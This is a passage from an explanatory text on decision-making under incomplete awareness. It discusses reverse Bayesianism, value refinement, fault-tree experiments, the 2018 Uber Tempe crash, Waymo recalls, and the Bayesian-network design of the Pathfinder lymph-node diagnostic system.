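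People can follow this rule, unlike one that refers to the grand world. But it relies on somebody feeling uneasy about the right thing. In experiments with lists of possible causes, people have often failed to notice how much was missing, so a group may be comfortable only because its members share a blind spot. If nobody remembers the guests until they arrive, the first table was requisite even though it left them out, and the omelette may already have been thrown away.

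### Possibilities nobody had thought of

*Awareness growth* occurs when a person recognises a possibility or distinction that their earlier list left out. Dietrich (2016), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, describes a planner choosing where to build a nuclear power station on an island. If the planner has thought of a tsunami but not of the direction it might come from, his list of states is too coarse, and splitting "tsunami" into four directions is a *refinement*. If he has never thought of a tsunami, adding one is an *expansion*. Savage's small worlds are coarse but leave no state out entirely, so they fit the planner who needs only a refinement.

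Conditionalization can't handle an expansion, because the planner has no old probabilities that involve tsunamis. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for such cases. If E and F are events the person was already aware of, their relative probabilities should stay the same:

P₁(E) ÷ P₁(F) = P₀(E) ÷ P₀(F)

where P₀ is the probability before the discovery and P₁ the probability after it. Suppose it occurs to the cook that the sixth egg may be hard-boiled, and he gives this a probability of 0.1. The other two probabilities shrink in proportion, from 0.95 to 0.855 for a good raw egg and from 0.05 to 0.045 for a rotten one, so the odds are still 19 to 1. If he then learns that the egg isn't hard-boiled, conditionalization takes him back to 0.95 and 0.05. In this sense the rule is conditionalization in reverse. It doesn't say how probable the new possibility is, so the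 0.1 has to come from somewhere else.

Karni and Vierø define a state by which outcome each act would lead to, so three acts and six outcomes give 6³ = 216 conceivable states, though the cook thinks only two of them are possible. Adding a seventh outcome, such as a guest falling ill, raises the number to 343. Adding a new act also creates more states, as in their example of the invention of sound recording.

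People can also discover a new link between a known act and a known outcome. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever, but did not consider it possible that the bowls contributed to the fever. Conditionalization cannot raise a probability from zero, whereas Karni and Vierø's rule moves some probability to the new link and reduces the rest proportionally. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later developed a more general version, in which discovering a new outcome can also rule out states that had seemed possible.

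The main objection to reverse Bayesianism is that a new possibility may bear on the old ones. Suppose the cook has just moved into the flat and realises that the previous tenant may have left the egg behind. He thinks this is as likely as not, and that an egg left behind would have only an even chance of being good. The probability of a good egg falls to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.725, and the odds fall from 19:1 to about 2.6:1. Under reverse Bayesianism they would have stayed at 19:1, which seems plainly wrong. The difference matters to his choice, since the saucer beats the bowl at any probability between 0.5 and 0.9, even with no guests.

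In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson ask whether the Bayesian practice of leaving unaffected beliefs unchanged can extend to growing awareness. In a talk based on the joint work, Stefánsson concluded that reverse Bayesianism is not right in general and that the arguments for it are not compelling, but he defended a more restricted principle. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) distinguishes the expansion of a person's awareness from ordinary updating on information that came with the discovery, though the two can happen together. On this account, reverse Bayesianism describes the special case in which there was no such information. The account works well if the cook found the tenant's name on the egg box, but it is less convincing if the thought merely occurred to him, because then it is hard to say what he learned.

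In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to counterexamples by the philosopher Anna Mahtani. He argues that a theory must explain how a person revises the list of possibilities before it can offer a rule for extending probabilities to the new list.

These disputes are about probabilities, but the guests changed a utility. Dietrich's theory covers both. When awareness changes, his rule for probabilities resembles Karni and Vierø's, and the utilities of the outcomes that remain on the list keep their relative spacing. "No omelette" is no longer on the list, because the cook now distinguishes a ruined family breakfast from a ruined breakfast with guests. The theory therefore permits a utility of −10 for the second, but it doesn't determine whether −10 is right.

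### The value of refining one's values

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a counterpart of Good's theorem for people who are unsure what they want. Suppose the cook's best option is to make his guests an omelette, which he values at 5. He hasn't considered whether to put ham in it. He expects that if he thought about it, he would value one version at 7 and the other at 3, but he doesn't know which. If he doesn't think about it, he is equally likely to make either version and gets 5 on average, but if he does, he can make the better one and get 7.

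The general proof is short. Let the best current act split into two versions with utilities u₁ and u₂, and let q be the probability of the first version given that the person performs the act. Since the better of two unequal numbers is higher than any average that gives weight to both,

E[max(u₁, u₂)] > E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂] = U₀

where U₀ is the act's current utility. The equation on the right is an assumption that London and Mohseni call the *refinement reflection principle*. It requires people not to expect that further thought will, on average, make an act look better or worse than it does now. They also assume that the person thinks the two versions may differ in value, and that thinking costs nothing.

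In London and Mohseni's example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and quarrel over it. Each sees a choice between dividing it and fighting for the whole. On reflection, the arborist realises she mainly wants the seeds, and the baker realises he mainly wants the rind. If each gives 9 points to the favoured part and 1 to the other, cutting both parts in half gives them 5 points each, while giving her the seeds and him the rind gives them 9 each. London and Mohseni prove that under certain conditions refinement can be expected to improve the outcome even in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. One condition is that the players think the refined payoffs might not be exactly opposed, which rules out chess and poker.

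Refinement may also settle a conflict between two values without anyone weighing them against each other. Someone torn between honesty and kindness might see only two options, to tell a friend the truth or to keep quiet. But telling the truth can mean blurting it out at dinner or explaining it gently in private, and the gentle explanation may be both more honest and kinder than silence. London and Mohseni show that this can happen under fairly mild conditions, though a given dilemma may remain no matter how much someone thinks about it.

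The theorem's gain comes from splitting an act into options the cook can choose between, such as ham and no ham. Splitting the egg's condition into good and rotten doesn't let him choose a good egg. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a strict gain from considerations like the guests, which change what an outcome is worth without adding an option. Thinking of them helps only if it might change which act he prefers, as in Good's theorem.

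When thinking takes time and effort, London and Mohseni's rule is to keep refining as long as the expected gain from the next refinement at least makes up for the time and effort it takes. If successive refinements bring gains of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and each takes time and effort worth 0.4, the cook should stop after three, with a net gain of 3.5 − 1.2 = 2.3. To apply this rule, he has to estimate what he would gain from distinctions he hasn't drawn yet, which is close to Savage's problem of the bettor and the remote digit of π. A cook who has often been surprised by guests he forgot can make a rough guess, but a planner who has never heard of tsunamis has little basis for one.

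The rule also assumes that the expected gains shrink steadily towards zero, so that the most valuable distinctions come first. If they don't, a person may stop at a distinction that isn't worth drawing and never reach a much better one later. In Busetto's case, the photographs that did most to free her came to light only after years of argument about DNA.

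## Causes missing from the list: car faults and the 2018 Tempe crash

A cook who decides that his table is good enough is also judging how much it leaves out. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested how well people judge this in *Fault Trees*, published in 1978 and again in 2012. A *fault tree* is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. Engineers use fault trees to estimate how often a complex system will fail, but the experiment used a simpler subject, a car that won't start.

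### Why a car won't start

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports an experiment in which college students imagined 100 trips that started at least a minute late because the engine wouldn't start, and estimated how many of the delays came from each cause. One group saw the full tree, which had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with only three of the named branches, plus "all other problems". All the students were warned in the instructions that the named branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

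The first shorter tree left out the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Students who saw the full tree blamed these three for 39 delays in 100 and other problems for 7.8. Students who saw the shorter tree should therefore have put about 46.8 under "all other problems" if they noticed the gap, but they put 14.

| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | Shorter tree (29 students) | Full-tree figures, rescaled without the missing causes |
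|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | 43.2 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | 31.6 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | 12.4 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | – |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 12.8 |

The last column shows what conditionalization would give someone who had just learned that the three missing causes were never responsible. The students' answers are very close to it, although nobody had told them this. The group with the other shorter tree, which left out the battery, the fuel system and the engine, did a little better, putting 22.7 under "all other problems" when the full tree implied 61.1.

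Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience made the same mistake. With the first shorter tree they put 21.5% under "all other problems", against the 44.1% implied by other mechanics' answers to the full tree. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as lay people, which is a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing causes' share to "all other problems" and the students moved only 16%. The two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 members, so this difference could be chance. However, a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

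Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The first is availability: people judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, so they overlook causes the tree leaves out. The second is ambiguity. The branches have vague borders, so someone who thinks of a worn-out starter may count it under "battery" if the tree has no better place for it. The third is credibility, since people may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes. This would make the students' answers partly reasonable, because an expert's list is evidence about which causes are common. It is a weaker excuse for the mechanics, who blamed the ignition for a quarter of all failures when the tree included it.

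In a second study, people who saw a tree with some branches left out gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start than people who saw the full tree.

This mistake can be dangerous in engineering. Slovic and colleagues mention a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which damaged all five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core because their control cables ran too close together. Suppose each of five such systems fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, all five fail together once in 10 billion times. Adding a branch for a fire that disables all five systems once in 10,000 times makes the estimate about a million times higher.

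### What people want from a business school

It is more surprising when people forget their own aims, since they know better than anyone what they want. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked MBA students to imagine they hadn't yet chosen a business school and to list every objective relevant to the choice. The students then saw a master list of 28 objectives, ticked the ones that mattered to them, and marked which of these matched something they had already written.

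The 62 students who filled in the forms correctly had written down 7.4 objectives on average. They ticked 13.6 on the master list, and only 6 of those matched their own lists. They had missed the other 7.6, even though all of them had recently made this decision in real life.

A long list may tempt people to tick things they hardly care about, so the students also ranked their ten most important objectives. One in ten had not listed the objective they ranked first, and 71% had missed at least one of their top five. Bond and colleagues ran two more studies, one with students who were then choosing a summer internship, and found a similar pattern among 12 executives at a technology company. They conclude that people rate the objectives they miss almost as highly as the ones they think of.

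The business school study supports a weaker claim. The missed objectives made up 56% of those the students ticked. If they had been as important as the rest, about 2.8 of each student's top five would have been missed objectives, but the average was 1.4. People therefore tend to remember what matters most to them. But a table built from these students' lists would still have left out one or two of the five things they cared about most.

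Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, tested ways to help people think of objectives they would otherwise miss. They distinguish people who don't think broadly enough, and so miss whole types of objective, from people who don't think deeply enough about the types they do consider. People listed more objectives when they were given the names of categories, or when they were warned that important objectives were missing and challenged to do better. Showing them sample objectives helped less. The warning in the fault-tree instructions was only that the list was probably incomplete, and it had little effect. People may search harder when told that they have missed something important.

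The researchers wrote their master list after brainstorming and talking to former students, so the study couldn't count any objective that none of them had thought of.

### The last 5.6 seconds

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, which was in control while a human operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs it from the car's records.

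The system detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For example, it normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects classified as "other" and treated them as standing still. Whenever an object's class changed, the system stopped using its earlier positions and treated it as new.

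The woman's class changed many times:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the left lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
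| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

Each change of class erased the record of her movement. When a class lasted long enough for a new record to build up, the system predicted that she would travel up the left lane, because that was the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles there. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her to the right, but by 1.2 seconds she was fully in the car's path and that was no longer possible.

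A person crossing a road at an ordinary walking pace of about 4.5 feet a second covers roughly the width of a traffic lane in three seconds. The woman's earlier positions therefore showed where she was heading, however the system classified her. An object's past movement is still relevant in Carnap's sense when its type is uncertain, so the system was discarding relevant evidence it already had.

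The car did not brake even when the system recognised the danger. Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a change in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber said it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the crash, and by then it couldn't. With 0.2 seconds left, an alarm sounded and the system began to slow the car gradually, but the car hit her at 39 mph.

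The delay probably mattered less than the late prediction. By a rough calculation that ignores brake lag, the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph if it had braked immediately, because Uber's limits made the brakes come on slowly. To avoid hitting her, the system would have had to predict her path earlier.

### A possibility the company knew about

The NTSB found that the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", and one sentence of its report gives this as the reason the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Elsewhere, the report describes a narrower fault in more detail. The system could identify people as pedestrians away from crosswalks, but it did not give them the goal of crossing the road. It might still have predicted a crossing from a person's observed speed and direction, as long as it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.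 The missing goal was so harmful in this case because the system also kept changing the woman's classification and dropping her earlier positions.

People at Uber knew that pedestrians cross in the middle of a block, so this was not a case of awareness growth. The company trained its operators to watch for them, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers during tests. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The central reservation beside the crash site had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, along with signs telling people not to cross there. But the software had no goal that represented this knowledge.

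The designers included the class "other" for objects the system couldn't identify, but they treated everything in that class as stationary. An unidentified object therefore counted as harmless unless it was already in the car's path. The students with the shorter fault trees made a similar mistake, since they also had a category for all other causes and underestimated how often the cause would fall in it.

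### The other causes

The NTSB did not include the missing goal in its statement of the probable cause, which was that the operator failed to monitor the road and the driving system because she was looking at her phone. Records show the phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

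The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risks, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to deal with *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB also listed as factors that the woman crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's transport department did too little to oversee the testing of automated vehicles.

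Uber also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman moved. The emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British research group, repeated the crash on a track with a dummy, and the standard car either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

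An attentive operator, functioning emergency brakes, or software that predicted crossings would each probably have saved the woman's life. But predicting crossings helps only with pedestrians, whereas an attentive operator can also respond to a fallen tree or a loose trailer that the software doesn't represent. Research that the NTSB cites suggests that people are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, so a company that keeps adding missing cases to its software may make its operators less able to catch the ones that remain.

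### What adding a case can do

After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing anywhere. Uber also made the system keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, removed the one-second delay, and let the car brake hard even if this would only make a crash less severe. These last three changes are more valuable than the first because they don't require anyone to have foreseen a particular kind of object. Uber simulated the Tempe crash with the new software and found that the car would have braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. The result is encouraging, but the simulation tested the software on a case Uber already knew about.

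Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has had trouble with stopped school buses, a situation that is even easier to foresee. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) gives the history. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going round a stopped school bus that had its lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo told the regulator that it had finished updating the software on all affected cars by 17 November, and it filed a formal recall in December. The recall affected 3,067 cars, according to Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026).

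A software recall of this kind can add the missing case to every car in a fleet within weeks, whereas each human driver has to learn about school buses separately. But the new code also has to recognise a stopped bus in every position, traffic condition and light in which one may appear. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Bot Mutiny reports that "a majority" of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

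The regulator has not reached a finding, and its statement doesn't show that the update failed. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the two months before the update and 30 in the ten months after it. Most of the incidents would have come after the update, but the monthly rate would have fallen from ten to three. If the fleet was driving more miles by then, the improvement per mile would be even larger. The public version of NHTSA's filing omits the total number of incidents, so outsiders can't calculate the real rates. The later incidents show that the update didn't solve the problem completely.

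It is also useful to know how many kinds of trouble are still missing from the list. The fault-tree experiments suggest that people who simply look at a list will guess too low. In 1953 I. J. Good published a better method, which he credited to Alan Turing. If a company has recorded N incidents, and f of them are of a kind that has occurred only once, then the probability that the next incident will be of a new kind is roughly

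f ÷ N

If 12 of 200 incidents are one-offs, this gives 6%. The method relies on records instead of imagination, but somebody has to decide which incidents count as the same kind. It also assumes future driving will resemble past driving, which it may not if the company moves into a new city. The method estimates how often new kinds of incident will occur, but not how serious they will be.

At the end of November 2026, Waymo issued two recalls of all 4,488 of its vehicles for two more kinds of failure. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes and says that Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways because it has no final fix.

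With this measure, Waymo has removed a set of situations from the world in which its software has to work, without adding anything to the software's list. Uber did the same when it resumed testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. In Savage's terms, both companies kept their small world and stopped their cars from leaving it. The restriction takes effect immediately and covers even freeway hazards that nobody has described, but passengers lose the faster route. It would be much harder to use against the other two problems, because a school bus or a police officer may turn up on almost any street the taxis use.

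## Pathfinder: encoding an expert's knowledge of lymph node disease

Uber and Waymo added missing cases to their software after something had gone wrong. In the 1980s, researchers in California tried to encode a whole field of expertise in advance. Their program, Pathfinder, helps pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases from slices of the node viewed under a microscope. If a pathologist mistakes Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, for mononucleosis, a benign infection, the patient goes without treatment that could save their life. The opposite mistake puts a patient through unnecessary chemotherapy and radiotherapy.

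Such mistakes were common. Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani's *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (1992) cites a study of almost 9,000 lymphoma cases in which specialists changed general pathologists' diagnoses of certain diseases up to 65% of the time. Bharat Nathwani, a specialist, supplied Pathfinder's medical knowledge. The program covers more than 60 diseases and more than 130 findings, about 100 of which are visible under a microscope.

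In a sample consultation, the user reports that follicles (round clusters of immune cells) fill more than 90% of the slice, lie back to back and have marked polarity. Pathfinder revises the probability of each disease and recommends looking for monocytoid cells, a type of immune cell. When the user reports that these are prominent, only the early phase of AIDS remains possible.

### How many numbers?

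Suppose that a patient has exactly one of 60 diseases and that there are 100 yes-or-no findings. The findings can combine in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, so the number of combinations of a disease with a set of findings is

60 × 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7.6 × 10³¹

All but one of these combinations need their own probability. Nathwani eventually supplied probabilities at about 350 an hour. At that rate, supplying all of them would have taken him more than 10²⁵ years.

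The first medical programs to use probability avoided this by assuming that findings are independent given the disease, much like the assumption about the three findings in Busetto's case. The probability of a disease D is then proportional to

P(D) × P(f₁ | D) × P(f₂ | D) × … × P(fₙ | D)

where f₁ to fₙ are the reported findings. This takes 60 × 100 = 6,000 probabilities for the findings and 59 for the diseases. Many real findings have more than two possible values, so the version of Pathfinder that made this assumption needed 16,620 probabilities for 60 diseases and 112 findings.

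The other simplification, that a patient has only one disease, suits lymph nodes well because two diseases in the same patient almost always appear in different nodes or in different parts of one node. The assumption that the findings are independent is harder to defend.

### One observation counted twice

In some diseases, the sinuses (the channels between the follicles) are much more likely to be partly or completely destroyed when follicles are abundant. To see why this matters, suppose diseases A and B are equally common, and a pathologist has examined 100 patients with each.

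| | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| Abundant follicles | 80 | 20 |
| Destroyed sinuses | 80 | 20 |
| Both | 76 | 19 |
| Both, if they were independent | 64 | 4 |

Either finding alone makes A four times as likely as B. A program that assumes independence multiplies the two ratios and gets 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94 for A. But of the 95 patients who had both findings, 76 had A, which is a probability of 0.8. In both diseases, 95% of patients with abundant follicles also have destroyed sinuses. So once the pathologist has seen the follicles, the sinuses are irrelevant in Carnap's sense, but the program counts them as new evidence.

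The assumption can also make a program miss evidence. Heckerman and Nathwani give the example of necrotizing lymphadenitis, which has two subtypes. One always involves dead tissue, and the other never involves large numbers of plasma cells, so a patient with many plasma cells and no dead tissue has neither. But if a program treats the subtypes as one disease, in which a quarter of patients have no dead tissue and a quarter have many plasma cells, it will multiply these figures and calculate that one patient in 16 has both features, when none do. Splitting the disease into its subtypes solves the problem, much as Savage's cook solved his by splitting the states.

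### Rules and certainty factors

The group knew about these problems and at first avoided probability. The first version of Pathfinder, begun in 1983, used if-then rules from ordinary logic. It could not represent uncertainty, and because it worked through its rules in a fixed order, it asked irrelevant questions that frustrated Nathwani.

The usual way to handle uncertainty came from MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing and treating bacterial infections. An expert gave each rule a *certainty factor* between −1 and 1 to show how much the "if" part should raise or lower belief in the "then" part. One example is "if peritonitis then appendicitis, 0.7" (peritonitis is inflammation of the abdominal lining). If two rules with factors of 0.7 support the same conclusion, MYCIN combines the factors into 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.91.

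This looks like an alternative to probability, but Heckerman showed that a positive certainty factor can be read as a disguised likelihood ratio λ, with

certainty factor = (λ − 1) ÷ λ

A factor of 0.7 corresponds to a ratio of 3.33. Multiplying two such ratios gives 11.1, which corresponds to a factor of 0.91. MYCIN's formula therefore treats pieces of evidence as independent, so it counts overlapping evidence twice. It also requires independence among patients who don't have the disease. These patients have a mixture of other diseases, and findings that are independent within each disease are usually not independent across the mixture.

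Rules of this kind also ignore where a belief came from. If a patient has vaginal bleeding, a ruptured ectopic pregnancy becomes more likely, and so does peritonitis, which it can cause. The rule then raises the probability of appendicitis, when that probability should fall because the pregnancy would already explain the peritonitis.

The group next tried the Dempster–Shafer theory, another method of combining evidence. Then, without telling Nathwani, they switched the program to probabilities, assuming that findings were independent. After a few cases he exclaimed that its diagnoses had improved significantly. According to Heckerman and colleagues, a formal study later confirmed that this version agreed with him more closely than the versions using Dempster–Shafer or certainty factors.

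The program still had a serious fault, because Nathwani had assigned zero probability to too many findings that were only unlikely. Heckerman (1991), in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, reports that it misdiagnosed over 10% of cases because an unlikely finding had ruled out the correct disease. No later evidence could then raise that disease's probability above zero. Nathwani had also been going through all the findings for one disease at a time, and he found it much easier to take one finding and compare its probability across diseases. He reassessed all the probabilities in this order, paying close attention to rare findings.

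### Drawing only the dependencies that matter

There is a wide range of possibilities between assuming that all findings are independent and assuming that any of them may depend on any others. A *Bayesian network* lets an expert choose among these. It is a diagram in which each variable has arrows coming from the variables it directly depends on, called its parents. The arrows may not form a loop. A variable's parents screen it off from all the variables that come before it, so the probability of any complete description is a product of small pieces:

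P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

In the example above, the disease is a parent of both findings, and an arrow runs from the follicles to the sinuses. Disease A then requires three probabilities. The probability of abundant follicles is 0.8, and the probability of destroyed sinuses is 0.95 if the follicles are abundant and 0.2 if they are not. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.95 gives the correct probability of both findings, 0.76.

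A yes-or-no finding with k yes-or-no parents besides the disease needs 2ᵏ numbers for each disease. If each of 100 findings had two such parents, 60 diseases would require 60 × 100 × 4 = 24,000 numbers. This is four times as many as independence requires, but still manageable.

The diagram has few connections only if its builder adds the variables in a sensible order. In an example from *Heckerthoughts* (Heckerman, 2023), a builder who starts with credit card fraud can make a petrol purchase depend only on fraud, and a jewellery purchase depend on fraud and the cardholder's age and sex. A builder who starts with the purchases and adds fraud last has to connect every pair of variables.

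A finding with many parents is still expensive, since ten yes-or-no causes require 1,024 probabilities. The *noisy-OR* rule reduces this to 11. It assumes that each cause, if present, has its own chance of producing the finding, that these chances are independent, and that one success is enough. If qᵢ is the chance for cause i and q₀ covers everything not listed, then

P(finding absent) = (1 − q₀) × the product of (1 − qᵢ) over the causes present

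Suppose flu produces a fever with probability 0.8, a kidney infection does so with probability 0.6, and unlisted causes do so with probability 0.05. A patient with both diseases then has a fever with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.924. The rule fails if one factor blocks another's effect, as a drug that lowers fever would. Pathfinder considers only one disease at a time, so it doesn't need the rule to combine diseases. The rule is more useful in general medicine, where a patient may have several diseases at once.

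### Getting the network out of one expert

Heckerman and Nathwani tried to draw Pathfinder's network directly and failed. Heckerman would ask whether, given any disease, seeing one finding would change Nathwani's belief about another. Nathwani sometimes replied that he had never thought about the two together, because each helped to distinguish diseases in a different group. Heckerman called these groups "small worlds", as Savage might have.

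Heckerman's solution was the *similarity network*. Nathwani first linked diseases that pathologists were likely to confuse, until a path connected every disease to every other. For each linked pair, he imagined the patient had one of the two diseases, listed the findings that helped tell them apart, and drew the arrows among those findings. For two forms of Hodgkin's disease, only four findings mattered. Software then merged the diagrams, keeping every arrow from each.

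Working through the pairs also reminded Nathwani of several findings that the previous version had left out because he hadn't thought of them. The MBA students in Bond and colleagues' study, by contrast, needed someone else's list to remind them of what they had left out.

A second device, the *partition*, reduced the number of probabilities. For each finding, Nathwani grouped the diseases that gave it the same probability. For one change in the follicles, he sorted all 63 diseases into five groups. The partitions also removed a source of error. The amount of dead tissue depends on how aggressive a disease is, but in the earlier version Nathwani had estimated the probabilities for this finding separately for each disease. He could rarely repeat an estimate to more than one significant figure, so the program had treated accidental differences between his estimates as evidence.

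| | Independent findings | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | 60 | 63 |
| Findings | 112 | 108 |
| Probabilities the program needs | 16,620 | 74,854 |
| Probabilities Nathwani supplied | 16,620 | 13,736 |
| Hours listing diseases and findings | 8 | 8 |
| Hours drawing the network | – | 35 |
| Hours supplying probabilities | 35–40 | 39 |

The network has 4.5 times as many probabilities, but Nathwani supplied fewer of them because the software derived 61,118 from the partitions.

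These hours leave out testing and the years Heckerman spent developing the method. The proof that merging the small diagrams gives a correct network assumes that no probability is zero, but many of Pathfinder's were, so Nathwani spent over eight hours checking the merged network by hand, a task he called "quite painful". In the book's acknowledgements, Heckerman thanks him for four months of work building and evaluating the model.

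### Fifty-three cases

Heckerman and Nathwani (1991), in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, tested whether the extra work was worthwhile. A community pathologist examined slides from 53 cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani, and entered what she saw into both versions. Nathwani then rated each version's probabilities from 0 to 10 without knowing which version had produced them. The average rating was 7.99 for the version that treated findings as independent and 8.94 for the network.

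The network's rating was higher by more than 1.5 points in 12 cases. Only three of these involved dependent findings that the pathologist had reported together, so double counting was not the main reason for the difference. In five, the network had helped because it let Nathwani answer easier questions. For example, the colour of the material inside large cells depends on their type. With the network, he could give a separate probability for each type instead of averaging over the types in his head.

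A rating doesn't measure how much an error matters to the patient, so the researchers also measured losses in *micromorts*, where one micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. The diagnosis implied by each version's probabilities matched the one implied by Nathwani's in 47 cases with independent findings and in 50 with the network. The average loss was 340 micromorts with independent findings and 16 with the network. Nathwani valued a micromort at $20, so the network was worth about $6,000 per case. At $400 an hour for the two builders, three cases would recover the cost of the additional 40 hours.

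This estimate is uncertain because the losses came from six cases in one version and three in the other. The researchers calculated that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The comparison slightly favoured the older version, since they had refined it on over 300 imaginary cases and the network on only about 70.

The experiment shows that the network reproduced Nathwani's judgement closely. Heckerman and Nathwani also conclude that the network was at least as accurate as Nathwani himself, but the experiment cannot establish this. Nathwani's own reading of the reported findings was the standard of correctness, so he had a loss of zero by definition, and failing to find a significant difference in 53 cases doesn't show that there is none.

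The researchers didn't use the patients' true diseases as the standard because, in another study, a non-specialist's errors in recognising findings were large enough to hide the difference between the two versions completely. Asking specialists to enter the findings didn't help, because they tended to recognise the disease at once and then report mostly the findings that confirmed it. Pathfinder could combine the evidence it received almost as Nathwani would, but it never received much of the relevant evidence on the slide.

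The commercial version went on sale in 1988 with a videodisc of images to help users recognise findings. About 200 pathologists were using it by 1992.

### Choosing the next test

Pathfinder needs utilities as well as probabilities to recommend what to look at next. Each pair of a true disease and a diagnosis needs a utility, and 60 diseases give 3,600 pairs. Nathwani grouped diseases with the same treatment and outlook into 36 classes, which left 1,296 pairs. The researchers then broke many of the utilities down into shared parts, such as the harm of delaying a treatment. The utilities still took about 60 hours to assess, longer than the probabilities.

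Nathwani supplied the utilities by imagining himself as the patient. For serious outcomes, he stated what risk of immediate, painless death he would accept to be healthy again. For minor ones, he stated how much he would pay to avoid them, and his $100 to avoid two weeks of antibiotics was equivalent to a loss of five micromorts. Other patients might answer very differently, and the best diagnosis depended somewhat on the answers. The builders therefore limited Pathfinder to reporting probabilities and recommending further findings to look for, and did not let it recommend a diagnosis. In an informal check, its recommendations about findings stayed much the same even with a crude set of utilities that only distinguished benign diseases from malignant ones.

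For each finding that the user hasn't reported, Pathfinder calculates what the evidence would be worth, as the hiker could for her barometer. It then subtracts the cost of looking and recommends the finding with the highest remainder, or none if no remainder is positive.

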